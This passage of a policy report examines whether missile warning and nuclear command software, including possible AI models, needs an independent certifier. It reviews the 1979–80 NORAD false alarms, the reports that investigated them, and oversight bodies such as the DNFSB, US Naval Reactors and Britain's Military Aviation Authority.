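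GAO also looked at the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route that bypasses many of the usual steps. By February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing 15 of about 110 programmes on this route, and its staff warned that the services could use the route to avoid tests the law requires. The Air Force began developing the replacements for the SBIRS satellites this way in 2018. DOT&E still covered missile warning in its fiscal 2025 report, which includes an entry on S2E2.

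The office had no Senate-confirmed director when it published that report in March 2026. Carroll Quade, who was performing the director's duties, wrote that the office had kept its objectivity and independence, and promised to support the Secretary's effort to speed up acquisition. An office can do both, but an acting head has less standing to tell the Secretary that a favoured programme isn't ready.

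On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its public website. A defence official said the links were removed because foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, demanded an explanation from Hegseth. POGO has put copies of the reports on its own site and argues that the removal appears to break laws that require an unclassified annual report and its publication online.

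The official's concern has some basis, since anyone could read in the 2016 report that SBIRS needed more people to defend it against hackers. But DOT&E already kept the details of such problems in classified reports, and adversaries had had years to copy the old public ones. Outsiders learned from those public reports about the GEO-1 deficiency and the thresholds that Block 20 missed. Without new ones, they would learn about the next software release mostly from the organisations that built or accepted it.

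### Reviews that apply to AI

Directive 3000.09, the Department's policy on autonomous weapons, probably does not cover missile warning either. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It calls for realistic testing, and senior officials must approve some of these weapons before development and again before fielding. Missile warning software reports launches but does not engage targets. The directive would become relevant if someone connected the software to a weapon that could fire by itself.

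The Department's guidance on testing AI is more relevant. DOT&E issued a manual for operationally testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024, and the Department published a guidebook for developmental testers two months later. DOT&E applies its guidance mainly by reviewing the test plans of programmes on its oversight list, so the manual affects fewer programmes when the list is shortened. Even before the cuts, the office reported that testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against technologies such as AI (Bertuca, 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*).

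Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 emphasises speed. It treats testing and certification requirements as possible obstacles to fielding AI, and it gives officials a way to waive requirements that Congress did not impose. They could not waive the director's right to approve test plans for major programmes, which is in statute. The manual on testing AI and Directive 3000.09 are the Department's own rules, and STRATCOM's certification appears to be one too. It is unclear whether the waiver power extends to nuclear command and control, and there is no public sign that anyone has used it there.

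Officers who favour AI in nuclear command and control have mostly offered assurances about the launch decision. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports on a panel at which Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara promised that the president would always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. The president could still make that decision on the basis of a false warning. Major General Ty Neuman came closer to addressing this problem when he said that AI is only as good as its data and that a human must make sure the data are right. A missile warning crew can compare one sensor with another, but it does not have time to re-examine everything the software has discarded. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force called for robust testing, validation and oversight mechanisms, but TWZ does not report her saying who should provide them.

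If the Space Force replaced the Block 20 clutter filter with a learned model, military testers would run it beside the old filter, the operating command would accept it, and STRATCOM would presumably certify it. If the programme was on its list, DOT&E could ask how the developer had trained the model. Six months later, the developer might retrain the model to recognise a new kind of missile. After an ordinary update, engineers can see which lines of code have changed and concentrate on those, but retraining can alter every weight in the model. The published rules don't make clear whether the retrained version would need a new certificate, or who would have to ask for one.

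## What did outside investigators find after the false warnings of 1979 and 1980?

Most of what outsiders know about faults in missile warning computers comes from false alarms at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, between November 1979 and June 1980. Two senators and the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) investigated the alarms and published reports. Declassified memos now show what the Secretary of Defense was telling the president at the time.

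### November 1979: test data on the live display

On 9 November 1979 the displays in NORAD's underground command post in Colorado showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The computers automatically passed the warning to other command centres. Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote to President Carter that a test scenario had entered the live system by accident, an explanation forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). NORAD's crew could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they began the procedures for a real one. An officer in the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference, which is one level below the conference that brings in the president.

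Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed contradictions in less than a minute. They could do so because some sensors sent data directly to them as well as to NORAD. The infrared satellites were working normally and showed no launches. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars had detected none. The conference judged the attack false within six minutes.

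Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of the nuclear forces. But according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. The Archive also quotes Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, on a 3 a.m. call to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Gates said Brzezinski was told that 2,200 missiles were coming and was a minute from calling the president when he learned that the alarm was false. The Archive dates the call to November, but the hour fits the alarm of 3 June 1980 at least as well, which began at 2:26 a.m.

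Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats this explanation. But after four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force chief of staff that NORAD's investigators could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

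Brown had assured Carter that such an incident could not happen again, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Yet test data passed as real twice in March 1980. On 5 March the computer at a new radar site not yet in service treated a simulated target as real. On 6 March an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) gives two accounts of the second mistake, one blaming the operator and the other his instructions. The new precautions had still made test data much less dangerous. A general was monitoring each test, the staff recognised both errors at once, and no forces reacted.

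### June 1980: random twos in the missile counts

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In 1980 a 46-cent integrated circuit failed in the device that prepared these messages, and the device began replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own displays received their data by another route, so its staff could not see what they were sending.

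The fault first appeared on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began a technical investigation. On 3 June the display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, moments later, 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, puts the appearance of 2,020 missiles at SAC six minutes after the first false display. After 12 minutes the Pentagon's display also showed an attack.

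*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater 1980) gives three reasons why the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the displays at different command posts showed different attacks. A threat assessment conference still followed, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The conference set off the launch procedure for Pacific Command's airborne command post, which took off even though NORAD had by then confirmed that there was no attack. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first false display.

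NORAD then changed its software to catch the error if it recurred, and ran the system in the same configuration to find the cause. The false attack reappeared on 6 June despite the software change. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that some SAC crews started their engines again. This alert lasted 17 minutes. NORAD switched to a backup computer that did not use the faulty device.

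### What the investigators could see

Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, a Democrat and a Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee, began their inquiry in June 1980 at the chairman's request. Hart visited the Pentagon command centre and NORAD, where officers briefed him. Committee staff visited SAC and interviewed defence officials. The senators wrote a classified report and a public one.

GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) was the agency's fourth report on these computers in under three years. GAO was short of time, so it worked mainly at NORAD's headquarters, using official documents, NORAD's written answers and material from its earlier reviews. It compared its evidence with the Senate and Air Force reports. Neither public report describes investigators reading the source code or testing the equipment. NORAD, the Air Force and outside companies did the detailed technical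 work. Air Force Communications Command, for example, inspected more than 3,000 wires and corrected the errors it found.

GAO has much of the independence a certifier would need. Its head serves a single 15-year term, and Congress pays for its work and receives its reports. It has a legal right to most agency records and can sue for them, though there are exceptions, including for some intelligence activities. But GAO can only make recommendations, so it had no power to keep NORAD's computers out of use.

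Those computers belonged to a system called 427M, which by 1981 had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. NORAD was still developing and testing it on the machines that processed live warnings. According to records in the National Security Archive, NORAD officers had seen the danger before the November alarm and asked for a separate test computer, but their superiors turned them down for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force built a separate test facility for $16 million. Hart and Goldwater report that officials took less than two months to give approvals that normally took 12 to 18.

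GAO blamed the June alarms partly on weak checks of outgoing messages, which allowed one bad component to announce an attack. NORAD made several changes:

- New programs compared each outgoing message with the data that had gone into it.
- A new display showed NORAD's staff what they were sending to other command posts.
- Messages that tested the lines no longer looked like attack warnings with zeros in them.
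- Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

The two investigations disagreed about the government's rules for buying computers. The senators complained that NORAD had to follow the same procedures as an office buying a payroll computer, so its equipment was out of date before it entered service. They wanted Congress to exempt warning computers from these rules. GAO found no evidence that the rules had caused either the false warnings or the delays to 427M. NORAD had finished the purchasing phase in the usual 34 months, but it then expected to spend 121 months getting the system to work, when 30 was typical.

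GAO attributed those delays to divided management and to a 1970 decision by the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff to make NORAD use standard military computers. Those computers were not designed to process data as it arrived. NORAD had to postpone 49 warning requirements and spend nearly a quarter of its software budget on making the standard programs fast enough.

GAO's figures are persuasive, but its review was requested by Representative Jack Brooks, whose name is on the 1965 law that the senators were criticising. An investigator outside the Department of Defense can still be working for someone with an interest in the findings. However, the Air Force's own inspector general agreed with GAO. His September 1980 report called 427M a failure and gave the same main causes, so an internal reviewer could evidently be candid about a bad system after it had failed.

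### The replacement computers

In 1981 GAO thought NORAD was planning sensibly for new computers, due between 1986 and 1988. But when GAO testified to Congress in September 1985, it saw similarities between the system's condition then and four years earlier. Its summary of the testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, records that the system still used incompatible computers and that false events had not stopped. In June 1986 GAO found that NORAD and the three other main command centres did not process and display warning data identically, according to The IT Law Wiki. Officers could therefore see different pictures of the same event even when no component had failed.

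GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) reported that, after almost eight years, no phase of the five modernisation programmes was operational. Congress then required the Air Force to combine them, and GAO's *Defense Acquisition Board Should Address NORAD's Computer Deficiencies* confirms that it did. GAO's later *Costs to Modernize NORAD's Computer System Significantly Understated* found that the combined programme still had no single accountable manager. The Air Force was also postponing some requirements to stay within its near-term budget and schedule. GAO estimated that a complete system would cost at least $360 million more than the Department had told Congress.

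| Recommendation | Result |
|---|---|
| Let NORAD manage its own computer contracts (GAO) | NORAD took over the remaining contracts in September 1979 |
| Install an uninterruptible power supply (GAO) | Still missing in September 1985, but due that November |
| Stop making NORAD use standard military computers (GAO) | The Joint Chiefs had not agreed by May 1981 |
| Replace 427M (GAO) | No phase of the replacement was operational by July 1989 |
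| Exempt warning computers from normal purchasing rules (Hart and Goldwater) | Officials approved two urgent purchases, but GAO opposed a general exemption |
| Put management of the warning system under one commander (Hart and Goldwater) | The Air Force combined the computer programmes, but without one accountable manager |

The Air Force and NORAD quickly made changes that would prevent another embarrassing alarm, but they were much slower to fix the management problems that GAO had been describing since 1978. Congress had more success than GAO because it could attach conditions to their funding.

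The senators also recommended keeping the job of deciding whether the country was under attack separate from that of responding. The officials they questioned all agreed, though hardly anyone had formally studied the question. The argument for separation is also relevant today, because the command that directs the nuclear forces certifies the warning sensors.

### Did the safeguards work?

Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, used these incidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) to compare two theories of how organisations handle dangerous technology. The optimistic theory is that organisations can avoid serious accidents by giving safety priority, training people well and adding backups. The pessimistic one, which the sociologist Charles Perrow called normal accident theory, is that if a system has many interacting parts and leaves little time to correct mistakes, some failures will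 eventually combine in ways nobody foresaw. Sagan concluded that the history of US nuclear forces fitted the pessimistic theory better.

Sagan was especially doubtful that nuclear weapons organisations learned from near-accidents. The cause is often unclear, and people who report their own mistakes risk blame. Secrecy keeps the details from other units and from outsiders who might question the official explanation. Leaders also benefit from blaming a cheap component or a careless technician, which diverts attention from their own decisions about the system's design. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan argues that officials convinced themselves the system was "foolproof".

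The declassified record supports much of this. Before June 1980 NORAD kept no records of the false messages its equipment generated, although its spokesmen thought there might be two or three a year. The State Department told NATO allies that the November fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, but Sagan found that there had been no such alert. In June, Brown promised Carter that the Department would be "brutally honest internally" but make its repairs with "a minimum of publicity". Neither the senators' public report nor GAO's mentions the 28 May alarm. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, published by the National Security Archive, says the public did not know about that alarm until 2012. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a memo on the repairs, became public in January 2025 with a passage on warning procedures still blanked out.

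Others read the same events as proof that the safeguards worked. After the November alarm, Brown told Carter that human judgment could override the computers' mistakes. The June alarms weakened his confidence in the computers but not in the people. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) was confident that human safeguards would catch every false alert, whatever its cause. He added that starting engines was a modest precaution compared with SAC's practice in the 1950s and 1960s of keeping armed bombers in the air. Hart and Goldwater also concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. An opinion piece on Warrior Maven, a defence website, cites their report to argue that claims of a near miss are greatly exaggerated, and points out that no alarm had ever led to a missile attack conference. In 1985, however, GAO testified that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature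 reactions".

The defenders are probably right that the United States was far from war. According to the National Security Archive, the New York Times reported in June 1980 that missile crews had gone on higher alert. But no bomber left the ground, and officers with independent data quickly rejected the warnings. These alarms were fairly easy to reject, though, because the sensors showed nothing and the June numbers made no sense. Sagan worried that a false alarm might coincide with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. In 1979 officers held 78 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America. If such detections came at random, the chance of one during a half-hour false alarm was about 0.4%. With three such alarms a year, the two would coincide about once in 75 years. Most false alarms were shorter, which lowers the risk, but a crisis could raise it by increasing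 military activity on both sides.

The senators were also concerned by "an air of confusion" at the command posts after officers had decided that the June data were false. They asked whether the same people could have recognised a real attack that began amid stray data, which even a record of catching every false alarm would not show.

Sagan's claim about learning is only partly right. NORAD launched fighters in November 1979 but not in June 1980, and its new message checks addressed the design fault as well as the faulty chip. But it got a separate test facility only after a public failure, although its own officers had already asked for one.

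### Which faults could a certifier have caught?

Of the false warnings, the November alarm is the one a certifier with authority to refuse approval would have been most likely to prevent. The certifier would only have had to ask how NORAD kept test data away from live warnings, without finding the exact fault, which NORAD never managed to reproduce. NORAD's officers could have told it that they wanted a separate computer, and it could then have made that computer a condition of approval. The Air Force would have found that condition harder to turn down than a budget request.

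But the certifier would have had to act before the system reached its formal readiness milestone. Hart and Goldwater report that 427M came on line in 1979, while GAO gave November 1981 as the target for that milestone, called initial operational capability. NORAD was therefore relying on the system about two years before the target date. A certifier that waited for the milestone would have made its decision after both sets of false alarms.

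A certifier could not have predicted when the chip would fail in 1980, but it might have asked what would happen if the device sent a wrong number, as engineers must when they assess an airliner's safety. Asking that would have exposed the risk of using attack messages to test the lines without checking what was sent. But experienced reviewers can miss such risks. GAO had issued three reports on NORAD's computers before June 1980, the last in March, and the recommendations it later listed from them concerned management, capacity and power. A certifier would have had to study how individual components could fail, which GAO had not set out to do.

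Certification would probably have done less to prevent the alarm on 6 June. NORAD was responding to an emergency and changed its software within three days. A certifier might have insisted on a proper test of the change, but it might equally have granted an exception so that NORAD could try to stop the false warnings.

The March errors would also have been hard to prevent completely. Verification caught the radar's mistake before the site entered service, so the existing checks had worked. A certifier could have demanded that the switch in Australia be harder to set wrongly, but it could not have prevented every human error. It also could not have eliminated alarms caused by real objects. In October 1979 a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a missile launch, and in March 1980 one of four missiles in a Soviet training exercise briefly appeared to be heading for the United States.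 GAO accepted that no system could cover every such case. A certifier would have had to decide how many of these alarms were tolerable and whether crews had enough independent data to reject them.

A certifier would have had good grounds to refuse 427M because its computers were inadequate. NORAD itself had objected to some of them but had to accept the Joint Chiefs' decision to use standard equipment, which a body outside the Department would not have had to do. But refusing would have kept the 1960s computers in service longer, and GAO did not find that the shortage of capacity had caused any of the false warnings.

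## Have other secret defence programmes been given independent overseers?

The usual objection to an outside certifier for missile warning software is secrecy. An enemy who learned the settings of a satellite's infrared filter would know how faint a missile's exhaust must be to escape detection, and could try to build such a missile. Each additional person who reads such material could leak it. A certifier that could not publish its reasons would also be asking the public to take its word, much as the military does now.

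Permanent overseers have had continuous access to American nuclear weapons plants, the US Navy's reactors, and British military aircraft and nuclear sites. A certifier of nuclear command and control software would need the same kind of access. GAO and two senators handled classified material when they investigated NORAD's false alarms, but their investigations began after the failure and ended once they had reported.

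### The board that oversees the weapons plants

In the 1980s the Energy Department both ran the nuclear weapons plants and regulated their safety. In 1988 it shut down its last reactors making tritium for warheads because of safety problems. That September Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). It did so in response to growing concern about how well the department was protecting workers and the public, according to *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* by Sosson (2026), an Energy Department official. Congress left the Secretary of Energy as both operator and regulator, with the board as a permanent outside critic.

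DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023) sets out the Board's powers. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. None may work for the Energy Department or have a significant financial relationship with it or its contractors. The Board may hire up to 130 staff, station inspectors at the plants, issue subpoenas that a court can enforce, and require the Energy Secretary to provide reports. It can't license a plant or fine its operator, and it must review new plant designs without delaying construction.

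Its main tool is the formal recommendation. The Board sends the Secretary a draft, considers his comments and then publishes the final version. He normally has 45 days to accept or reject it. If he rejects it, the Board must reaffirm or revise it, and he must explain his final decision to six committees of Congress. If he accepts it, he must send the Board a plan within 90 days and should normally complete the work within a year. He can drop an accepted recommendation because of its cost or its effect on the weapons stockpile, but he has to tell the president and Congress. When the Board finds an imminent or severe threat to the public, the president decides whether to accept the recommendation.

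The statute also addresses secrecy. The Secretary must give the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary for its work, including classified information. The Secretary may deny access only to people who lack a security clearance or don't need the information for their duties. The Board may not disclose protected information, and the duty to publish recommendations doesn't apply to classified material. One obvious weakness is that the Secretary grants the clearances.

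The law excludes the safety of nuclear weapons from the Board's remit. At Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle warheads, the Board can ask whether the building and procedures would protect people in an accident. It can see weapon data for that purpose, but it has no authority over the safety of the weapon's design. The law also excludes naval propulsion, the transport of nuclear explosives and materials, and certain commercial and waste facilities. Warning and launch software belongs mostly to the Department of Defense, which the Board doesn't oversee.

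The Board has kept one safety problem on the department's agenda since 2019 but has not been able to make the department act. Its recommendation that year concerned the tritium facilities at Savannah River in South Carolina, where an accident such as a fire started by an earthquake could give workers nearby a large dose of radiation. The Secretary rejected the recommendation, saying the department was already making improvements. In October 2023 the Board used its power to require reports and asked for an annual account of progress. The account due on 4 April 2026 did not arrive, but Sosson's overview later that month still listed the recommendation among the department's nuclear safety priorities.

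The Secretary's acceptance of a recommendation doesn't guarantee that the department will carry it out, either. In 2021 the Secretary accepted a 2020 recommendation on nuclear safety requirements, but five years later the department had still not delivered some of the work it had promised the Board.

The Board can still find problems that people inside a secret plant might prefer to keep quiet. In October 2025 it sent the department the results of an investigation into how Pantex checked the quality of components that keep nuclear explosives safe while people work on them. The investigation began with allegations from workers and identified 19 possible improvements. An outside certifier for warning software would also need a confidential way for workers to report problems, because a programmer may know about a fault that no test has revealed.

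In 1997 Congress considered going further. A provision reproduced in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code required the Board to compare its own oversight with full regulation by an outside agency such as the NRC. In 1998 the Board, which had an interest in the answer, advised against handing the plants to an outside regulator.

### The fight over access

In May 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that limited its dealings with the Board. The order exempted lower-hazard facilities and excluded workers on the department's sites from its definition of public safety. The Board's staff estimated that the order could limit oversight to 29% of the department's defence nuclear facilities, according to a DNFSB presentation (2018). All the Board's members, Republicans and Democrats, objected to the order, according to Energy Communities Alliance's *Bipartisan DNFSB calls on DOE, Congress for additional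 hearings and collaboration* (2018). The department shut the Board's staff out of meetings at one site twice in a row, according to Leone's *DNFSB Locked Out of Meetings at Nuke Sites After DOE Order* (2019).

HSToday reports that GAO found parts of the order inconsistent with the law. In December 2019 Congress amended the statute to make clear that the Board decides what access it needs, regardless of the hazard category the department gives a building. The department replaced the order in June 2020, and in 2022 the two agencies signed a memorandum on how they would work together.

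This settlement held for a few years. In its July 2025 report to Congress, DNFSB (2025) reported no denials of access. In January 2026, DNFSB (2026) reported delays but still no formal denials. On 10 March 2026, the holder of Sosson's post and a counterpart at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons plants, issued a memo on dealing with the Board. In a letter to the Secretary that April, DNFSB (2026) complained that the law does not give him the power, claimed in the memo, to refuse access by deciding for himself that a subject lies outside the Board's jurisdiction.

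The day after the memo, NNSA paused its support for a Board review of electrical testers at Pantex. Workers use these testers on nuclear explosives, and a fault could send electricity into the weapon. NNSA said it was considering whether the Board had jurisdiction over the review. It did not explain why, but the natural argument would be that the Board's remit excludes weapon safety. The Board replied that the testers are part of the plant's safety programme. If Congress gave a certifier authority over warning software but excluded, say, sensors or intelligence data, the military could dispute the certifier's access in the same way.

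By July the Board had counted eight explicit denials over six months, and its report to Congress called its access problems the most significant in its history (DNFSB (2026)). NNSA said that some documents were internal or contained decisions it had not yet made, that others covered facilities outside the Board's remit, and that certain meetings were for its own people. The Board did not record classification as a reason for any of the denials. For years it had received much of the material that NNSA was now withholding.

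The Board's letters give only one side, and the department has some defence. According to Sosson, it typically gives the Board more than 3,000 documents a year. Officials may also speak less freely about unfinished plans with a watchdog present. But that total means little if the few missing documents describe the most dangerous work. In November, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the Board still lacked full access to the Nevada nuclear site.

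The Board was also losing members. It needs three for a quorum, which it had already lacked from October 2023 until Patricia Lee joined in 2024. Its chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025, leaving two members, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). The law lets a member stay past the end of a term only if leaving would cost the Board its quorum. The Board had already lost its quorum, so this exception apparently did not cover Thomas Summers, the acting chairman, whose second term ended on 18 October 2025. Lee became the sole member, with a term that runs until October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). She alone signed the July 2026 report.

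The law allows the chair to issue recommendations during the first year without a quorum if another member agrees. That year ended in January 2026. The Spokesman-Review reports that GAO had warned the Board could then offer little more than nonbinding advice. Before he left, Summers delegated to senior staff the power to demand reports, but some Energy Department officials cited the missing quorum as a reason for not answering. The Board argues that the department's duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum.

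A president can therefore weaken this kind of overseer by leaving seats empty, without changing the law or dismissing anyone. The public also has less information about the plants, because the Board stopped posting its inspectors' regular reports while it works with the department on reviewing documents for sensitive information, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*.

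### How the Navy regulates its own reactors

The US Navy's reactor programme is much less independent than the Board and has a very good safety record. One director runs it for both the Navy and the Energy Department, under an executive order of February 1982 that Congress later wrote into law. The director is responsible for designing and buying the reactors, training the crews and setting the safety rules. The NRC does not license the Navy's reactors.

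The director normally serves eight years, though Admiral Hyman Rickover, who founded the programme, ran it for more than three decades. A director with a long term is likely to be in office when the consequences of a bad decision appear, whereas a military programme manager may have moved on. But the secretaries of the Navy and of Energy can agree to shorten or extend the term, and in 2015 Admiral John Richardson left after three years to lead the Navy.

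The programme gets some outside review, even though its designs are secret. Staff at the NRC, a civilian regulator, and the agency's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards have been able to examine and criticise new naval reactor designs, though the director can reject their advice. NRC's *ACRS Review Under Atomic Energy Act* lists naval reactors among the additional duties that the Commission refers to the committee. President Trump cut the committee's work in 2025, but the Commission may still refer extra duties to it, according to NRC guidance, so the committee's review of naval designs depends on the Commission continuing to ask.

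The Navy says its reactors have run for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year). This is strong evidence of safety. But if the true rate were one accident in every 2,300 reactor-years, or about one every 23 years with roughly 100 reactors in service, the Navy would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none in 7,000 reactor-years. The record therefore suggests that accidents are rarer than that, but can't show how much rarer.

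GAO inspected the programme's facilities and concluded in 1991 that its environmental, health and safety practices were adequate. Self-regulation later failed to catch instructors at the programme's training reactors in South Carolina cheating on qualification exams. The Navy learned of the cheating because one sailor reported it, and disclosed it in 2014. Investigators found that it had gone on for years.

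The Navy's success would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. The Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy* describes the programme's own laboratories and dedicated prime contractor. The programme has also spent decades improving one type of machine. Its first submarine core lasted about 62,000 miles, and today's last more than a million. NC3 is far more varied, so no director could know all of its systems equally well. The naval programme is good evidence that technical skill and clear responsibility can make up for a lack of independence, but it doesn't show that an organisation without that skill could safely regulate itself.

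### Britain after the loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. He concluded that fuel had probably overflowed or leaked and reached a hot air duct. Engineers had hurriedly added in-flight refuelling during the Falklands War in 1982, and nobody had properly examined the danger when the ministry later made the change permanent.

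The ministry had a good chance to find the danger before the crash. Between 2001 and 2005 BAE Systems, which maintained the design, wrote a safety case for the aircraft. A safety case is meant to identify every serious hazard and explain how the operator controls it. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards open and over 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the project's independent adviser, endorsed the work without reading BAE's main reports, and the RAF's project team accepted it. All three assumed that an aircraft that had flown for more than 30 years must be safe.

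QinetiQ was a separate company with its own engineers, so it would have met several formal tests of independence. The failure is a warning against relying on such tests alone, including the Air Force's rule that the developer and verifier of critical launch software must belong to different companies, and a certifier also has to check what the verifier did.

Haddon-Cave's main finding on airworthiness was that the ministry had allowed the decay of its system for ensuring aircraft were safe to fly. After 1998, cuts and repeated reorganisations led managers to focus on budgets and delivery, and responsibility for safety became spread so widely that no senior person clearly held it. He recommended a separate authority to regulate military airworthiness.

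In May 2008 the coroner at the inquest into the deaths said the Nimrod fleet had never been airworthy and should stop flying, but he had no power to enforce this. The ministry refused to ground the fleet, although it had by then stopped refuelling the aircraft in flight and shut off the hot duct system. It retired the fleet in March 2010.

The Military Aviation Authority began work the following month. It writes the safety rules for military flying, certifies new types of aircraft and approves the organisations that design and maintain them. It can also withdraw an approval. The commanders who operate the aircraft remain personally responsible for the risks they accept, so they can't treat a certificate as proof that somebody else has dealt with safety.

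The authority's record with software is mixed. It approved the basic design of the Army's Watchkeeper drone in 2013, and five of the drones crashed between 2014 and 2018. Accident investigators found that in at least two of the crashes the flight software had wrongly determined whether the aircraft had touched the ground. Nobody was hurt, and the ministry published the inquiries. A certifier can examine a design competently and still miss how software will interpret unusual sensor data. Misinterpretation of such data is also one of the main dangers in missile warning.

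The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator does a similar job for the reactors in Britain's submarines and for nuclear weapons work. British law exempts submarine reactors and the ministry's own nuclear sites from civil licensing, and the regulator instead issues authorisations with conditions modelled on those in a civil licence. Since 2015 both it and the aviation authority have belonged to the Defence Safety Authority, which is inside the ministry but outside the commands that operate the equipment. The Defence Safety Authority's head can go directly to the defence secretary, but its charter also comes from the defence secretary, who could change it without new legislation.

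The public may learn little from an internal overseer such as the nuclear regulator. In January 2012, instruments at a naval test reactor in Scotland detected radioactivity in the cooling water, a sign of a tiny breach in the fuel's casing. The ministry told the regulator but did not tell Parliament until March 2014. In its annual reports, which were public for about a decade, the regulator repeatedly warned of a shortage of qualified nuclear staff. The ministry stopped publishing the reports in 2017, citing national security.

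Britain's warhead factory at Aldermaston, run by AWE, also has a civil regulator. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which is independent of the defence ministry, licenses the site but doesn't regulate the design of the warheads. In 2018 it prosecuted AWE over an electrical accident there, and a court fined the company £1 million. The American Board has never had the power to license Pantex or prosecute its operator.

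### How the overseers compare

| | Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | US Naval Reactors | British military regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who appoints it?** | The president, with Senate approval | The Navy and Energy secretaries, with the president's approval | The Ministry of Defence |
| **Who pays it?** | Congress, through the Board's own budget | Congress, through the Navy's and Energy Department's budgets | The ministry |
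| **What may it see?** | By law, whatever it considers necessary, but less in practice since 2026 | Everything in its own programme | Military aviation and nuclear work within its remit |
| **Can it refuse approval?** | No | Yes, though it would be refusing its own work | Yes, by withholding or withdrawing approval |
| **To whom does it report?** | The Energy Secretary and Congress | The Navy and Energy secretaries | The defence secretary |

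Neither American body has both the independence and the veto that a certifier needs. The Board is outside the department it oversees but has no veto, while the naval director, who does have one, works for the owners of the reactors. The British military regulators can refuse an operating command permission, but they answer to the defence secretary, who may want a different decision. Of these bodies, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, in its oversight of Aldermaston, comes closest to an independent certifier, because it can refuse permission and doesn't answer to the defence ministry.

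The Board's dispute with NNSA also shows why a veto helps an overseer get documents. The Board can only complain to the Secretary and Congress, so NNSA can withhold a document and carry on working. If a certifier has to approve a system before use, the programme office has a reason to hand over documents, because missing evidence delays its own project.

### Does the secrecy objection survive?

These cases show that outsiders can oversee classified programmes. Civilians from separate agencies have worked inside weapons plants for decades, and the NRC's advisers have read naval reactor designs. Their governments gave them clearances and punish unauthorised disclosure, as they do with their own employees and contractors. Most of the engineers who write missile warning software work for private companies, so the military already trusts outsiders with it. A small team of certifiers would somewhat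 increase the risk of a leak, but there is no obvious reason they would be less trustworthy than the contractors.

A narrower version of the objection is more convincing. An overseer depends on others for its clearances, and the agency it watches may control them. The public can't check its most sensitive findings, and internal pressure may go unnoticed. Reporting to cleared members of Congress helps, but Congress had the Board's complaints about access in July 2026 and the Nevada dispute was still going on in November.

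The information needed to certify missile warning software may also be harder to share. An inspector at Pantex needs facts about American buildings, equipment and weapons. Someone judging a missile warning filter would also need to know what the United States has learned about foreign missiles and decoys, and sharing that could expose an intelligence source. Agencies restrict such information even among people with high clearances. None of these overseers has shown that an outside body could get it routinely.

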